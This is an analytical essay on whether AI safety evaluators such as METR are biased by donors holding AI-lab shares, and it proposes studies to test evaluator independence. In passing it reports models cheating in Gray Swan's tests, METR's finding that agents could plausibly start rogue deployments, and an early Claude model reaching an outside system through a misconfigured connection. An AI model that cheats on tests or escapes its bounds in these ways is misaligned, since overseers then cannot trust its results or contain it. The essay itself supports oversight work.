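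| Lab | SaferAI's grade, July 2025 (higher is better) | Cheating in Gray Swan's tests, December 2026 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35 percent | 4.1 percent (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 33 percent | 0.8 percent (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 20 percent | 8.0 percent (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 18 percent | 50.9 percent (Grok 4.7) |

SaferAI and Gray Swan both put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google and xAI, but they disagree about which of the top two is better. SaferAI put Anthropic slightly ahead, whereas Anthropic's model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's in Gray Swan's tests. This difference need not reflect the influence of Tallinn's money, because SaferAI graded policies and Gray Swan measured behaviour, nearly a year and a half apart, and a lab with a good policy can release a model that cheats. Gray Swan is also not a neutral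 standard for judging SaferAI's bias, since a startup may hope to sell its services to the labs it ranks.

Gray Swan and SaferAI can rank labs openly because they need less from the labs than METR does. Anyone can test a released model or read a published policy, but METR needs labs to grant it access. Among these evaluators, how much access each one needs explains how frankly it compares labs at least as well as who funds it does.

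### Why the same reviews fit both stories

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed a passage on the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading would also largely fit the March and May reviews. Defenders would expect this pattern from an honest evaluator examining weak arguments for a true conclusion. To critics, it is also what a captured evaluator, one that has come to serve the lab it is supposed to check, would produce, since it could criticise the method to protect its reputation while accepting the conclusion to protect the lab.

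So harsh words do not prove independence. They do Anthropic little harm as long as the conclusion stands, because customers and investors are still told that the risk from its models is low. Anthropic can easily address METR's complaint about a survey, but METR's warning that the hidden evidence looks worse than the public evidence damages trust in everything else Anthropic publishes. The October review is therefore better evidence of independence than the May one, even though METR was blunter in May about whether the report supported its conclusion.

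Mild verdicts do not prove capture either, because the risk may really have been low. If an impartial reviewer would agree with each of Anthropic's conclusions 90 percent of the time, and a captured one would always agree, the impartial reviewer would still agree five times in a row about 59 percent of the time. Five agreements should therefore raise a reader's suspicion of capture from 50 percent to only about 63 percent. The increase should be even smaller because the five reviews are not separate tests. Two concern Opus 4.6, two concern the August report, and a reviewer who accepted one conclusion would probably accept the next.

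METR found that agents could plausibly start rogue deployments, and it also stressed limits on the danger. Critics who expect METR to exaggerate danger can cite the finding, but an evaluator that simply wanted to cause alarm would have had less reason to stress those limits.

The published reviews are also a selected sample. Labs decide which evaluators to let in, and are unlikely to invite one they expect to be unfair, or perhaps just severe. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and any of the four labs could have left the *Frontier Risk Report* project without METR telling anyone. Anthropic let one critical review through, but we don't know whether any lab has blocked a more damaging one, or whether METR has ever decided against starting a project because it expected trouble.

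The published reviews are too few to separate the possible causes of any change in tone. The longest series is METR's five reviews of Anthropic. Over that period Anthropic's models became more capable, its evidence changed, and METR gained more access, so METR could have become more critical for reasons unrelated to money. Nobody outside METR knows how much each donor gave in those months. Matching even a clear change in tone to a change in funding would require a study designed for that purpose.

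Finally, the record contains no finding that would put donors under the most strain, such as a conclusion that Anthropic should shelve its best model. The two sabotage reviews and the May review all concerned models that customers were already using, and METR agreed each time that the risk was acceptably small or close to it. The five reviews therefore don't show how METR or its donors would behave if the evidence supported such a finding.

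## Dependence on one source of money and shared blind spots

Even if METR were willing to tell Anthropic to shelve its best model, the public would still rely on a small group of evaluators with overlapping donors and similar training. This would be a weakness even if every donor were impartial, because one funder's change of mind or one mistaken assumption could affect many evaluators at once.

### The evaluations that labs cite

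When a lab releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do and how the lab and others tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traced the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Labs had run 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders had run the other 166 or so, a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several labs' cards, and some had taken money from a lab they helped to evaluate.

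The evaluators' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Even a healthy field would probably be more concentrated than chance, because funders don't choose grantees at random, and a funder who likes one evaluator will often like another. Anthropic's shareholders cannot be the whole explanation, since governments and companies are among the recurring funders.

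The study could map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. It also relied on what labs chose to cite, so it probably missed work they didn't want to publicize, such as SaferAI's low grades. Its figures therefore describe the outside testing that labs publicize better than outside testing as a whole.

### Why four donors can count as one and a half

To measure how much a budget depends on its largest funders, an analyst can square each funder's share, add the squares, and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would make the budget just as concentrated.

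Suppose four funders provide 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent of an evaluator's budget. The squares of these fractions add up to 0.28, and dividing 1 by that sum gives the equivalent of about 3.6 equal funders. Now suppose the first three hold nearly all their wealth in one lab's shares. If that lab's share price falls, they will behave like a single funder who provides 80 percent of the budget. The squares then add up to 0.68, and the evaluator has the equivalent of about 1.5 equal funders.

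If the share price halved and those three donors cut their giving in proportion, their $8 million would become $4 million and the evaluator's budget would fall from $10 million to $6 million. If they held only half their wealth in the lab, the budget would fall to $8 million. Having more donors therefore protects an evaluator only if their wealth doesn't rise and fall together.

Anthropic's share price could plausibly halve, since the company is newly listed and the price has swung widely. Donors can soften a fall by committing money for several years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes recent support of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. It also confirms a link to Epoch that press accounts had left open. Neither organisation should have to cut staff because of one bad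 month in the stock market, but both will eventually need their funding renewed.

Epoch AI discloses in *Support Us* that it also invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. A slump in AI shares could therefore shrink its savings while leaving its largest known donor with less to give.

We can apply the same formula to AI safety philanthropy as a whole, using estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Many of the estimates are best guesses from public information, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. They cover research, training and policy work as well as evaluation.

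| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Others with an estimate | $29 million | $50 million |
| Equivalent number of equal funders | 1.8 | 2.6 |

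Coefficient provided about 72 percent of the total in 2025 and should provide about 56 percent in 2026. According to *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, Coefficient expects about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone for AI grants in 2026.

The field is becoming less concentrated, but much of the new money may depend on the same companies. If we count Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as one Anthropic-backed source, the figure for 2026 drops from 2.6 to 1.6. That is a worst case, since Good Ventures has billions of dollars in other assets and Longview has many kinds of donors. The OpenAI Foundation would provide some protection if only Anthropic ran into trouble, but much less if AI companies in general collapsed in value.

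An individual evaluator can be far more exposed than the field as a whole. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The fall may look worse than it was, because charities often record a multi-year grant all at once. Still, Redwood had to draw on its savings. Coefficient's latest support averages about $35 million a year, twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. An organisation that grew to fit that budget would find it very hard to shrink.

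Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a grantee accepts one Good Ventures dollar for each dollar from elsewhere, a new outside donor adds twice their gift to its budget, and losing that donor removes the same amount unless the grantee abandons its limit.

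### What happened when the largest donor changed course

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few areas, which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants, and would not enter new ones by default. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. Its staff had been interested in funding research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, but Good Ventures did not plan to pay for it. Participants in an online discussion of the announcement said the abandoned areas also included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates.

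The areas they named did not include AI model testing, and nobody linked the decision to shares in Anthropic. The grantmaker's staff could think an area was worth funding and still be unable to fund it. This is evidence of how much power one donor has, and that power would be the same if the donor had no stake in any lab.

Moskovitz joined the discussion, though his comments now appear without his name. He said that grants took energy, attention and political influence as well as money, and that he hoped other donors would share the burden. He objected when people reduced this to a concern about public relations. He also accepted a critic's account that his decisions had "a chilling effect" on Open Philanthropy's staff, which he said he had not intended. This is rare direct evidence of people anticipating what a donor wants, although they worked for the grantmaker, not an evaluator.

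The critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which had lost some of its Open Philanthropy funding. On a podcast described in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around the middle of 2023 or early 2024, which restricted what the grantmaker could support. He said a project had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If that is true, staff might see an evaluator planning to confront a powerful lab as a poor candidate for a grant, even when the donor would have backed it if asked.

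The host conceded that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response. In a comment reproduced with *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one listener objected that the discussion of reputation left out Moskovitz's other reasons, such as feeling morally responsible for what his money did. Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy as well as the donor. He thought its overall effect was bad even after allowing for the limits that Good Ventures imposed, though he was much less confident of that.

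One suggested remedy was for Good Ventures to give a large sum to an independent body and let it choose the grants. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. He said people in San Francisco already held him responsible for a controversial prosecutor because a group he had once funded later supported the prosecutor. A donor who expects to be blamed for everything that results from their grants has a reason to keep control of the money, regardless of what shares they own.

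Moskovitz does not seem to have punished Habryka for the criticism. *Lightcone Commons*, the 2026 announcement of a joint funding scheme that Habryka set up, lists Moskovitz as a tentative contributor of about $5 million. This one case counts against the idea that grantees must keep quiet to be funded, though it can't show how safe a less prominent critic would be.

### Selection without instructions

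An essay posted on a forum for effective altruists in early 2026 argues that money from Anthropic's staff could shape the field without anyone intending it. The movement's focus on AI safety led some members to take jobs at Anthropic, where their shares made them rich. They will now give away much of that wealth on the advice of people who share their views, and some of it will go to organisations that are supposed to oversee their employer. This would probably favour evaluators whose tests fit into Anthropic's safety policy and leave little for groups that want Anthropic to stop.

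According to the essay, capture begins when funding weakens an organisation's capacity to publish findings that threaten its funders, even if it has none yet. This explains why an evaluator's good record doesn't persuade critics. But it also makes a charge of capture very hard to refute, because nobody can observe whether an evaluator is able to publish such findings until it has some.

The essay anticipates the objection that thousands of employees won't all think alike, and that drug company employees also donate to the industry's critics. It answers that donors need only agree enough to bias the field. A reader added that the agreement may start before they are hired, since people who think Anthropic should not exist rarely apply to work there. That strengthens the selection argument but makes money a smaller part of the explanation, because these people might have funded the same evaluators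 if they had become rich in some other way.

The essay makes three predictions for the following five years:

- Money derived from Anthropic shares will grow to a dominant share of funding for AI safety nonprofits, which the author puts at more than 40 percent.
- Organisations that have recommended binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the field.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or from outside the industry.

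The first is the easiest to check but would show only dependence, not bias. The second bears most directly on the argument, although evaluators may grow faster than campaigners simply because they need expensive computing power. The third is a poor test because METR refuses donations from lab employees, so slow growth might show only that it had kept its own rule. The author also says the worry would be proved wrong if more than half of the field's money came from outside the industry and findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

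Campaigners may not stay funded even when their main donor wants limits on AI, as Tallinn does. Habryka said in a 2026 conversation that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had blocked its fast early grants to all advocacy organisations, delaying perhaps $3 million to $10 million for about 25 groups. Habryka was building a rival scheme at the time and estimating from memory. If the account is right, the delay came from a rule unrelated to the donor's shares in AI labs.

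### Why five evaluators can be worth little more than one

Suppose several evaluators estimate how much AI is speeding up a lab's research. Averaging their answers helps because one may guess too high where another guesses too low. It helps less if they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If N equally reliable evaluators make errors that correlate at r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent evaluators:

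N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Five evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.6 are therefore worth 5 divided by 3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation between errors | Two evaluators are worth | Five are worth | Twenty are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between evaluators' errors is 0.6, any number of evaluators is worth at most about 1.7 independent ones. Two evaluators who make unrelated mistakes would therefore do better than a hundred whose shared training produced that correlation. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI evaluators, so these figures show only how much it could matter. The formula also assumes that every evaluator tests for the danger in question, so it overstates the group's value when some or all of them don't.

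Everyday harm may be one such gap. Reuel, Goswami and colleagues found in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) that tests of general capabilities were widespread, while coverage of bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour practices was uneven. Legislators may soon write a similar emphasis into law. Kalkar and colleagues note that the Illinois audit requirement and two federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks. So does a draft bill from Anthropic, which would have the government act only on an imminent danger that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

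Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and lab staff hold such similar views of AI risk that the field could become an ideological "monoculture". Kalkar and colleagues have an interest too, since they work for organisations that would benefit from demand for broader testing. Choosing to test for the worst dangers first isn't a blind spot if evaluators have considered the alternatives, but it becomes one when a lab's customers take a finding of low catastrophic risk to mean that a model is safe for, say, screening job applicants.

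A second possible gap is how labs run themselves. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments mostly measure what a model can do, and they want auditors to examine a lab's security, management and controls on use as well. For example, a capability test would not have revealed the mistaken internet connection that let an early Claude Opus 4.6 reach an outside system, no matter how many evaluators ran the test.

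*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluators share the assumption that labs may carry on until someone proves a particular system dangerous, when labs should have to show that it is safe. It adds that the danger may arise during development, before the usual tests. Evaluators could fairly reply that the law already lets labs carry on, and that measuring a danger does not commit anyone to that assumption. But an evaluator whose work depends on labs continuing to build models has little reason to question the assumption.

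Funding can help to create shared assumptions even when donors don't intend it. Coefficient has paid for training programmes whose graduates work at labs, in government and elsewhere in AI safety. It also supported Cybench and LAB-Bench, two sets of questions that testers use to check AI models for dangerous hacking and biology skills before release. It reports that national AI safety institutes have adopted tests of this kind. If one of these tests misses an important skill, a lab, a charity and a government could all miss it, even though they have different funders.

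Coefficient has admitted it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been funding some of it. Coefficient's faster procedures may let more such mistakes through, since a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. But quick decisions could also help it correct mistakes sooner.

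### Other donors, governments and open dissent

A growing number of funds with many contributors spread decisions among more people, but most are small or rely on familiar names. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports that one of its funds granted a little over $1 million for frontier AI in six months, while Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety and security in August alone.

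Habryka's scheme is larger. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* projects about $20 million in first-round grants and opens participation to anyone giving away at least $100,000 in the year. Participants choose whose advice to follow and can bring their own advisers. However, Tallinn has offered $10 million on condition that others match it. If the round reached $20 million and Moskovitz gave his $5 million, two early investors in Anthropic would supply three-quarters of the money. The scheme would still make their decisions easier to challenge, because both investors would see other people's judgements of the same applicants.

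Government money protects better against a fall in share prices. In the four-funder example, suppose the fourth funder is a government and raises its contribution from $2 million to $8 million. The evaluator would then have the equivalent of two funders instead of 1.5, and a halved share price would cost it a quarter of its budget instead of 40 percent. METR already mixes public and private money, so such a mix is possible, at least for a famous evaluator. Government money would do less to reduce shared blind spots if governments hired from the same small pool and used the same tests.

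The best evidence that the field is not uniform is that its members disagree openly, including about Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed its shares. A community protecting its investment would surely have criticized the company less that week.

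Much of this disagreement is about how to prevent a catastrophe, so it may not correct the neglect of everyday harms. Tallinn's giving is a partial exception. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists nine of the twelve people who advised him on grants that year. The nine include Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Irene Solaiman, one of the researchers who found that tests of AI's social impacts were uneven. But Solaiman advised on a separate "fairness" track, so the two may have had little chance to change each other's minds about which evaluators to fund.

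## What evidence could settle the dispute

An evaluator can miss a real fault or report one that isn't there. Defenders and critics of donors with lab shares predict different mixtures of these errors, so researchers could test who is right by examining them. The tone of a report would be weak evidence. The table compares evaluators funded by Anthropic shareholders with similar evaluators that have no such donors.

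| Position | What it predicts for evaluators with such donors | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | They miss more faults than other evaluators do in Anthropic's models, but not in OpenAI's | They miss no more of Anthropic's faults, or are just as lax with every lab |
| Exaggerated danger | They raise more false alarms about what models can do, whichever lab made them | Later checks confirm their alarming findings as often as other evaluators' |
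| No difference | They make both errors about as often as other evaluators, at every lab | A gap appears in repeated studies and grows with the donors' stake |
| Greater severity | They miss fewer faults, including Anthropic's, without raising more false alarms | They find no more real faults, or their extra findings fail later checks |

An evaluator could be both alarmist about capabilities and lenient about safeguards, so a study should count the two kinds of finding separately. It should also include results that labs chose not to publicise. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that labs have used somewhat scary results to their own advantage, partly by choosing which ones to feature in system cards. A sample taken from those cards could make evaluators look more alarmist than they are.

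A study that finds no difference could show only that any difference is probably smaller than some amount, so both sides should agree in advance on how small a difference they would ignore.

### Giving two evaluators the same model

The most obvious test is to have evaluators with and without such donors examine the same model, with the same access, time and settings. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models inside several kinds of supporting software. One kind lowered Claude Opus 4.6's overall safety score by 15.5 percentage points, while two others lowered it by two points or less. If settings weren't matched, a gap between two evaluators could easily come from their software rather than their donors.

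One evaluator may also be stricter than the other with every lab, and testing a second lab's model helps to correct for that. Suppose the evaluator with Anthropic donors passes 80 percent of the Anthropic model's answers and 70 percent of the OpenAI model's, while the other evaluator passes 70 and 66 percent. The first evaluator scores Anthropic's model 10 points higher than OpenAI's, and the second scores it 4 points higher. The first evaluator's general leniency can't explain the 6-point difference between those gaps.

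Those 6 points might still have nothing to do with money. Expert witnesses in court also often favour the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that studies of real cases can't explain this pattern, because they are not true experiments. Lawyers may hire experts who already favour their side, just as donors may choose evaluators who already trust Anthropic.

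An experiment can separate the two explanations by randomly assigning whom people think they work for. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, leading some to believe they worked for the prosecution and others to believe they worked for the defence. The experts' scores tended to favour the side they thought had hired them, especially on the less standardised of the two tests they used.

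Researchers could give AI evaluators the same records of a model's behaviour, telling some that their funder is a charity with Anthropic shares and others that it is a government. This would show whether knowing about the shares changes their judgement. But finding no effect would not be very reassuring, because an imaginary funder for one afternoon is a weak substitute for a donor who may support an evaluator for ten years.

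The experiment should also record how evaluators weigh each piece of evidence, as well as their final verdict. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's statement about sexual abuse was credible. The participants' overall ratings did not differ clearly according to who had supposedly hired them, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those working for the lawyers on the child's side. METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in every review, so if METR's donors have any influence, it may be easier to see in how METR weighs each piece of evidence.

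Finding enough qualified people for an experiment would be hard. Otzipka and Volbert wanted at least 206 participants but lowered their target to 158 because so many volunteers lacked the necessary knowledge, and recruitment still took more than 14 months. METR has fewer than 30 technical employees besides its leadership, so an experiment of that size would need most people in the field to take part.

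### Why a handful of reviews cannot answer the question

Suppose evaluators without shareholding donors give Anthropic a favourable verdict half the time, and evaluators with them do so 70 percent of the time. That would be a serious bias. To find it, researchers would usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. They would also accept a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference when there is none. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂ and their average is p, the number of reviews needed in each group is:

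(1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the average is 0.6. The first term is 1.96 × √0.48, or about 1.36, and the second is 0.84 × √0.46, or about 0.57. The square of their sum is about 3.72, and dividing that by 0.04 gives 93 reviews in each group, or 186 in total.

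| Favourable verdicts in the two groups | Reviews needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50 and 90 percent | 19 |
| 50 and 70 percent | 93 |
| 50 and 60 percent | 387 |
| 50 and 55 percent | 1,563 |

METR has published five such reviews of Anthropic. If another evaluator had also published five, the difference between their verdicts would be statistically significant only if one had given at least four more favourable verdicts than the other. If their true rates of favourable verdicts were 50 and 70 percent, a gap that large would appear only about 4 percent of the time, so comparing the published reviews would almost certainly not reveal even a large bias.

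The total of 93 is also too optimistic, because reviews by the same evaluator are not independent. They share its staff, methods and opinions. If its verdicts correlate at 0.2, then by the formula for shared errors, 93 of its reviews provide about as much information as five independent ones. A good study would therefore need many evaluators as well as many reviews.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* has already linked about 166 outside evaluations to their funders. That is close to 186, but many of the evaluations come from the same evaluators, and few review a lab's whole safety case. Researchers could use the paper to plan a study, but not as a substitute for one.

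Even a large study can fail to settle a dispute. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined 71 teams that had used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. They reported that teams in favour of immigration tended to find more positive effects, largely because they chose different ways to analyse the data. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, found a coding error that had effectively left out 80 results from four teams. Once they corrected it, the link between teams' views and their findings was no longer statistically significant. A study of AI evaluators would probably have far fewer than 71 teams, so its researchers should publish their analysis plan in advance and their data afterwards.

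### Scoring many small items blind

Researchers could get much larger samples by breaking evaluations into small pieces. For example, evaluators might read short records of models doing tasks and judge whether each model broke a rule or hid what it was doing. They would score thousands of these records without knowing which lab had made the model.

An evaluator's staff could score some records with a randomly chosen lab's name attached. Suppose they flag a problem in 55 percent of the records labelled "OpenAI" but only 50 percent of those labelled "Anthropic". Since the labels are random, the gap must come from the label or from chance. Detecting it would take about 1,563 records per label, or 3,126 in all. At five minutes per record, ten people would each need about 26 hours. Each person should score records with each label, so that one unusually strict person does not distort the comparison.

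This design would show whether a particular evaluator favours Anthropic, but not why, even with thousands of records from that evaluator. To connect the bias to donors, researchers would have to repeat the test at several evaluators with different funding. If METR, SaferAI and the UK's AI Security Institute all favoured Anthropic equally, for example, that would point to a shared blind spot or Anthropic's reputation rather than its shareholders' money.

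Outside judges could also re-score an evaluator's old records without knowing the lab or the funder. If the evaluator had scored Anthropic's models more leniently than the judges did, but not OpenAI's, that would be evidence of bias towards Anthropic. Removing names may not be enough, since an experienced judge might recognise Claude from its style. Researchers should ask the judges to guess the lab afterwards and check how often they are right.

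AI judges would be cheaper, but using them creates other conflicts of interest. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found that the choice of judge, including an AI judge from the same provider as the model under test, changed how safe medical AI appeared. Claude would therefore be a poor judge of whether METR had evaluated Claude too leniently. *Safety Under Scaffolding* largely avoided this problem because 80.7 percent of its items were multiple-choice and were scored by a fixed rule. But no existing multiple-choice test would show whether a lab's monitoring could catch a model hiding its intentions.

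Instead of having reviewers score blind, the research organisation RAND gave reviewers of *AI Security Priorities* (2026) a full account of the authors' conflicts of interest and asked whether the method could have favoured the authors. The paper cites research that reviewers look harder when they know about a conflict. Judges could score a report blind, then score it again after learning who funded it. Any change in score would measure how much the donor's shares affect the judges' trust, rather than how good the report is.

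Blind scoring seems practical. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, which limit who knows what about matters such as its funding and relationships with labs. Staff who work in Anthropic's offices can't be blind to which lab they are testing, but colleagues or outsiders who score the records could be.

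The main weakness of small items is that they leave out an evaluator's most important judgements, such as what to investigate, how hard to push for access, and whether the evidence as a whole supports a lab's conclusion. METR's most serious criticism in October 2026 was about Anthropic's overall case, and no set of short records would have tested that judgement.

### Choosing evaluators by lot

A lab that chooses its own evaluator may choose a lenient one, which would bias any later comparison between evaluators. The Gujarat experiment avoided this by assigning pollution auditors at random and having other people repeat some of their measurements. An AI version would need a government or industry body with the power to assign evaluators, and labs willing to admit whichever evaluators they were assigned.

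A study would also need a way to find out which evaluators were right. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding tests of skill among evaluators' normal work, as forensic laboratories do, so that evaluators don't know which cases are real. An organiser could plant a known fault in a model to see which evaluators find it, and include some models without the fault to count false alarms. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the results would be more useful for comparing evaluators than for estimating how many real dangers they miss.

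Randomly assigning evaluators to labs keeps the safest labs from all ending up with the same evaluator, but the evaluators would still differ in ways other than their donors. A grantmaker could come closer to isolating the donors' influence by choosing at random whose money each evaluator receives. For example, Coefficient Giving, which has money from both Good Ventures and other donors, could tell each evaluator which source was paying and have outsiders re-check the work. However, the evaluators might guess what the study was about and take extra care, and all of them would still want Coefficient's next grant.

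New laws will increase the number of reviews, but slowly. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months. If the bill passed and covered ten labs, it would produce 20 reviews a year. Collecting 186 would take more than nine years, and the models, evaluators and donors might all have changed by then.

### Watching what happens when the money changes

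Researchers can also study changes they did not arrange, such as a donor selling their Anthropic shares. If those shares had made the evaluators they fund more lenient, the evaluators should become stricter with Anthropic, compared with other labs, after the sale. They would have to know about the sale before it could change what they thought the donor wanted. The end of a lock-up is less useful to study because the donor may then sell but might keep the shares for years.

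Researchers could also compare METR's reviews from before and after it banned gifts from lab employees. Before the ban, METR's head acknowledged in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". If employees' gifts had made METR gentler, its reviews should have become harsher after the ban. However, METR may have received very little of this money, in which case the ban changed little in practice.

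A before-and-after study can mislead if something else changed at the same time. METR became an embedded evaluator at Anthropic in October 2026, and Anthropic's models have improved quickly. A researcher should therefore also follow an evaluator whose funding stayed the same over that period. Transluce might serve as a comparison for METR's rule change if it accepted gifts from lab employees throughout, though it does different work.

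### Looking for missing reports and lost grants

Published reports don't show which evaluations were abandoned. A public register of planned evaluations would help, as registers have for drug trials. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before they start testing, explain any later changes, and separate planned tests from unplanned ones. If evaluators registered these plans publicly, researchers could see whether evaluations of Anthropic were abandoned more often when the evaluator had donors who held Anthropic shares.

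Labs may object that publishing a plan would reveal an unreleased model. The register could seal such entries for a year and publish only the number of sealed entries until then. Some projects will also end for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled model, so the rate at which projects disappear is more informative than any single case. But the register would not capture the most cautious kind of grantee anticipation, in which an evaluator avoids an awkward subject from the start and so never registers it.

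Grant records could show whether donors penalize evaluators for harsh reports. A researcher would compare how often funders renewed grants after harsh reports and after mild ones. Because harsh reports might also be lower in quality, blinded judges would first have to rate the work. The study would need enough rejected and successful applications to keep a few large grants from deciding the result.

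METR's fundraising is encouraging so far. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over six months. Its blunt review of Anthropic came out in May, during that period, and clearly did not ruin it. The figure is also some evidence against the prediction that METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, although that prediction covers five years and the commitments may be spread over several. But METR does not publish how much each donor gives, so outsiders cannot tell whether donors with Anthropic shares gave more, gave less or stopped.

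### What labs, donors and evaluators could publish now

Much of this research could begin with records that already exist.

| Who has the records | What they could release | What it would help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | How much they redacted from each report and why; which outside projects they stopped or left; test records with names removed | Whether mild reports are due to the labs' control over access instead of donors |
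| Donors | Roughly what share of their wealth is in each lab; dates of sales and transfers | Whether evaluators' treatment of a lab follows their donors' stake |
| Grantmakers | Whose money paid for each grant; refused applications with names removed | Whether severe critics lose funding |
| Evaluators | Each large donor's gifts, with dates; when funding rules changed; abandoned projects; findings that changed after a lab commented | Whether money changes what evaluators study and publish |

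Some of this evidence is easy to gather. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists every donation of at least $70,000 with its month and amount, including one of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A researcher could compare Epoch's work before and after that date without needing permission. METR and the spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna have released much less.

Evaluators already have templates to follow. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that reports describe, among other things, who the auditor is, what access they had and how they protected the integrity of the process. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, includes potential conflicts of interest in its minimum list. But neither would be enough for the comparisons above unless "conflicts" included donors' holdings, with amounts and dates.

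Donors would lose some privacy, and a grantmaker that published its refusals might embarrass applicants even without naming them, because the field is so small. A trusted university could hold the sensitive records and publish only the totals.

No published study compares evaluators by whether their donors own shares in a lab, and there is no public sign of one under way. Kalkar and colleagues call for research into when, why and how independent evaluators can be swayed. The nearest project is a computer simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), where AI models play labs, regulators and investment committees. Its simulated funders give money to labs, not evaluators, so it does not address this dispute. The researchers describe it as a way to generate hypotheses, and say that questions like these are hard to study in the real world because answering them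 requires knowing what would have happened under a different arrangement.

A better study would need funding. Brundage and colleagues want labs, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how good auditors are. If Tallinn or Good Ventures paid for a study of whether their own money causes bias, critics could object that the same money had biased a favourable answer. A government or a foundation with little money in AI would be a better funder. Defenders and critics could also design the study together and write down beforehand which results would change their minds.

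### What data cannot decide

All these designs test independence in fact. They could show whether evaluators with shareholding donors make different mistakes, and roughly how large the difference is, but not how much independence in appearance should matter when the findings are sound.

Institutions disagree about how much appearances should matter, even when they agree on the facts. UKRI's *Declaration of interests*, guidance from Britain's public research funder, warns that even the perception of competing interests may damage UKRI's reputation. MIT also considers appearances, but often lets the research continue. A survey could measure how much trust METR loses when informed people learn about a donor's shares. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what the donor's money makes possible and how much harm would follow if the public ignored a correct warning from METR.

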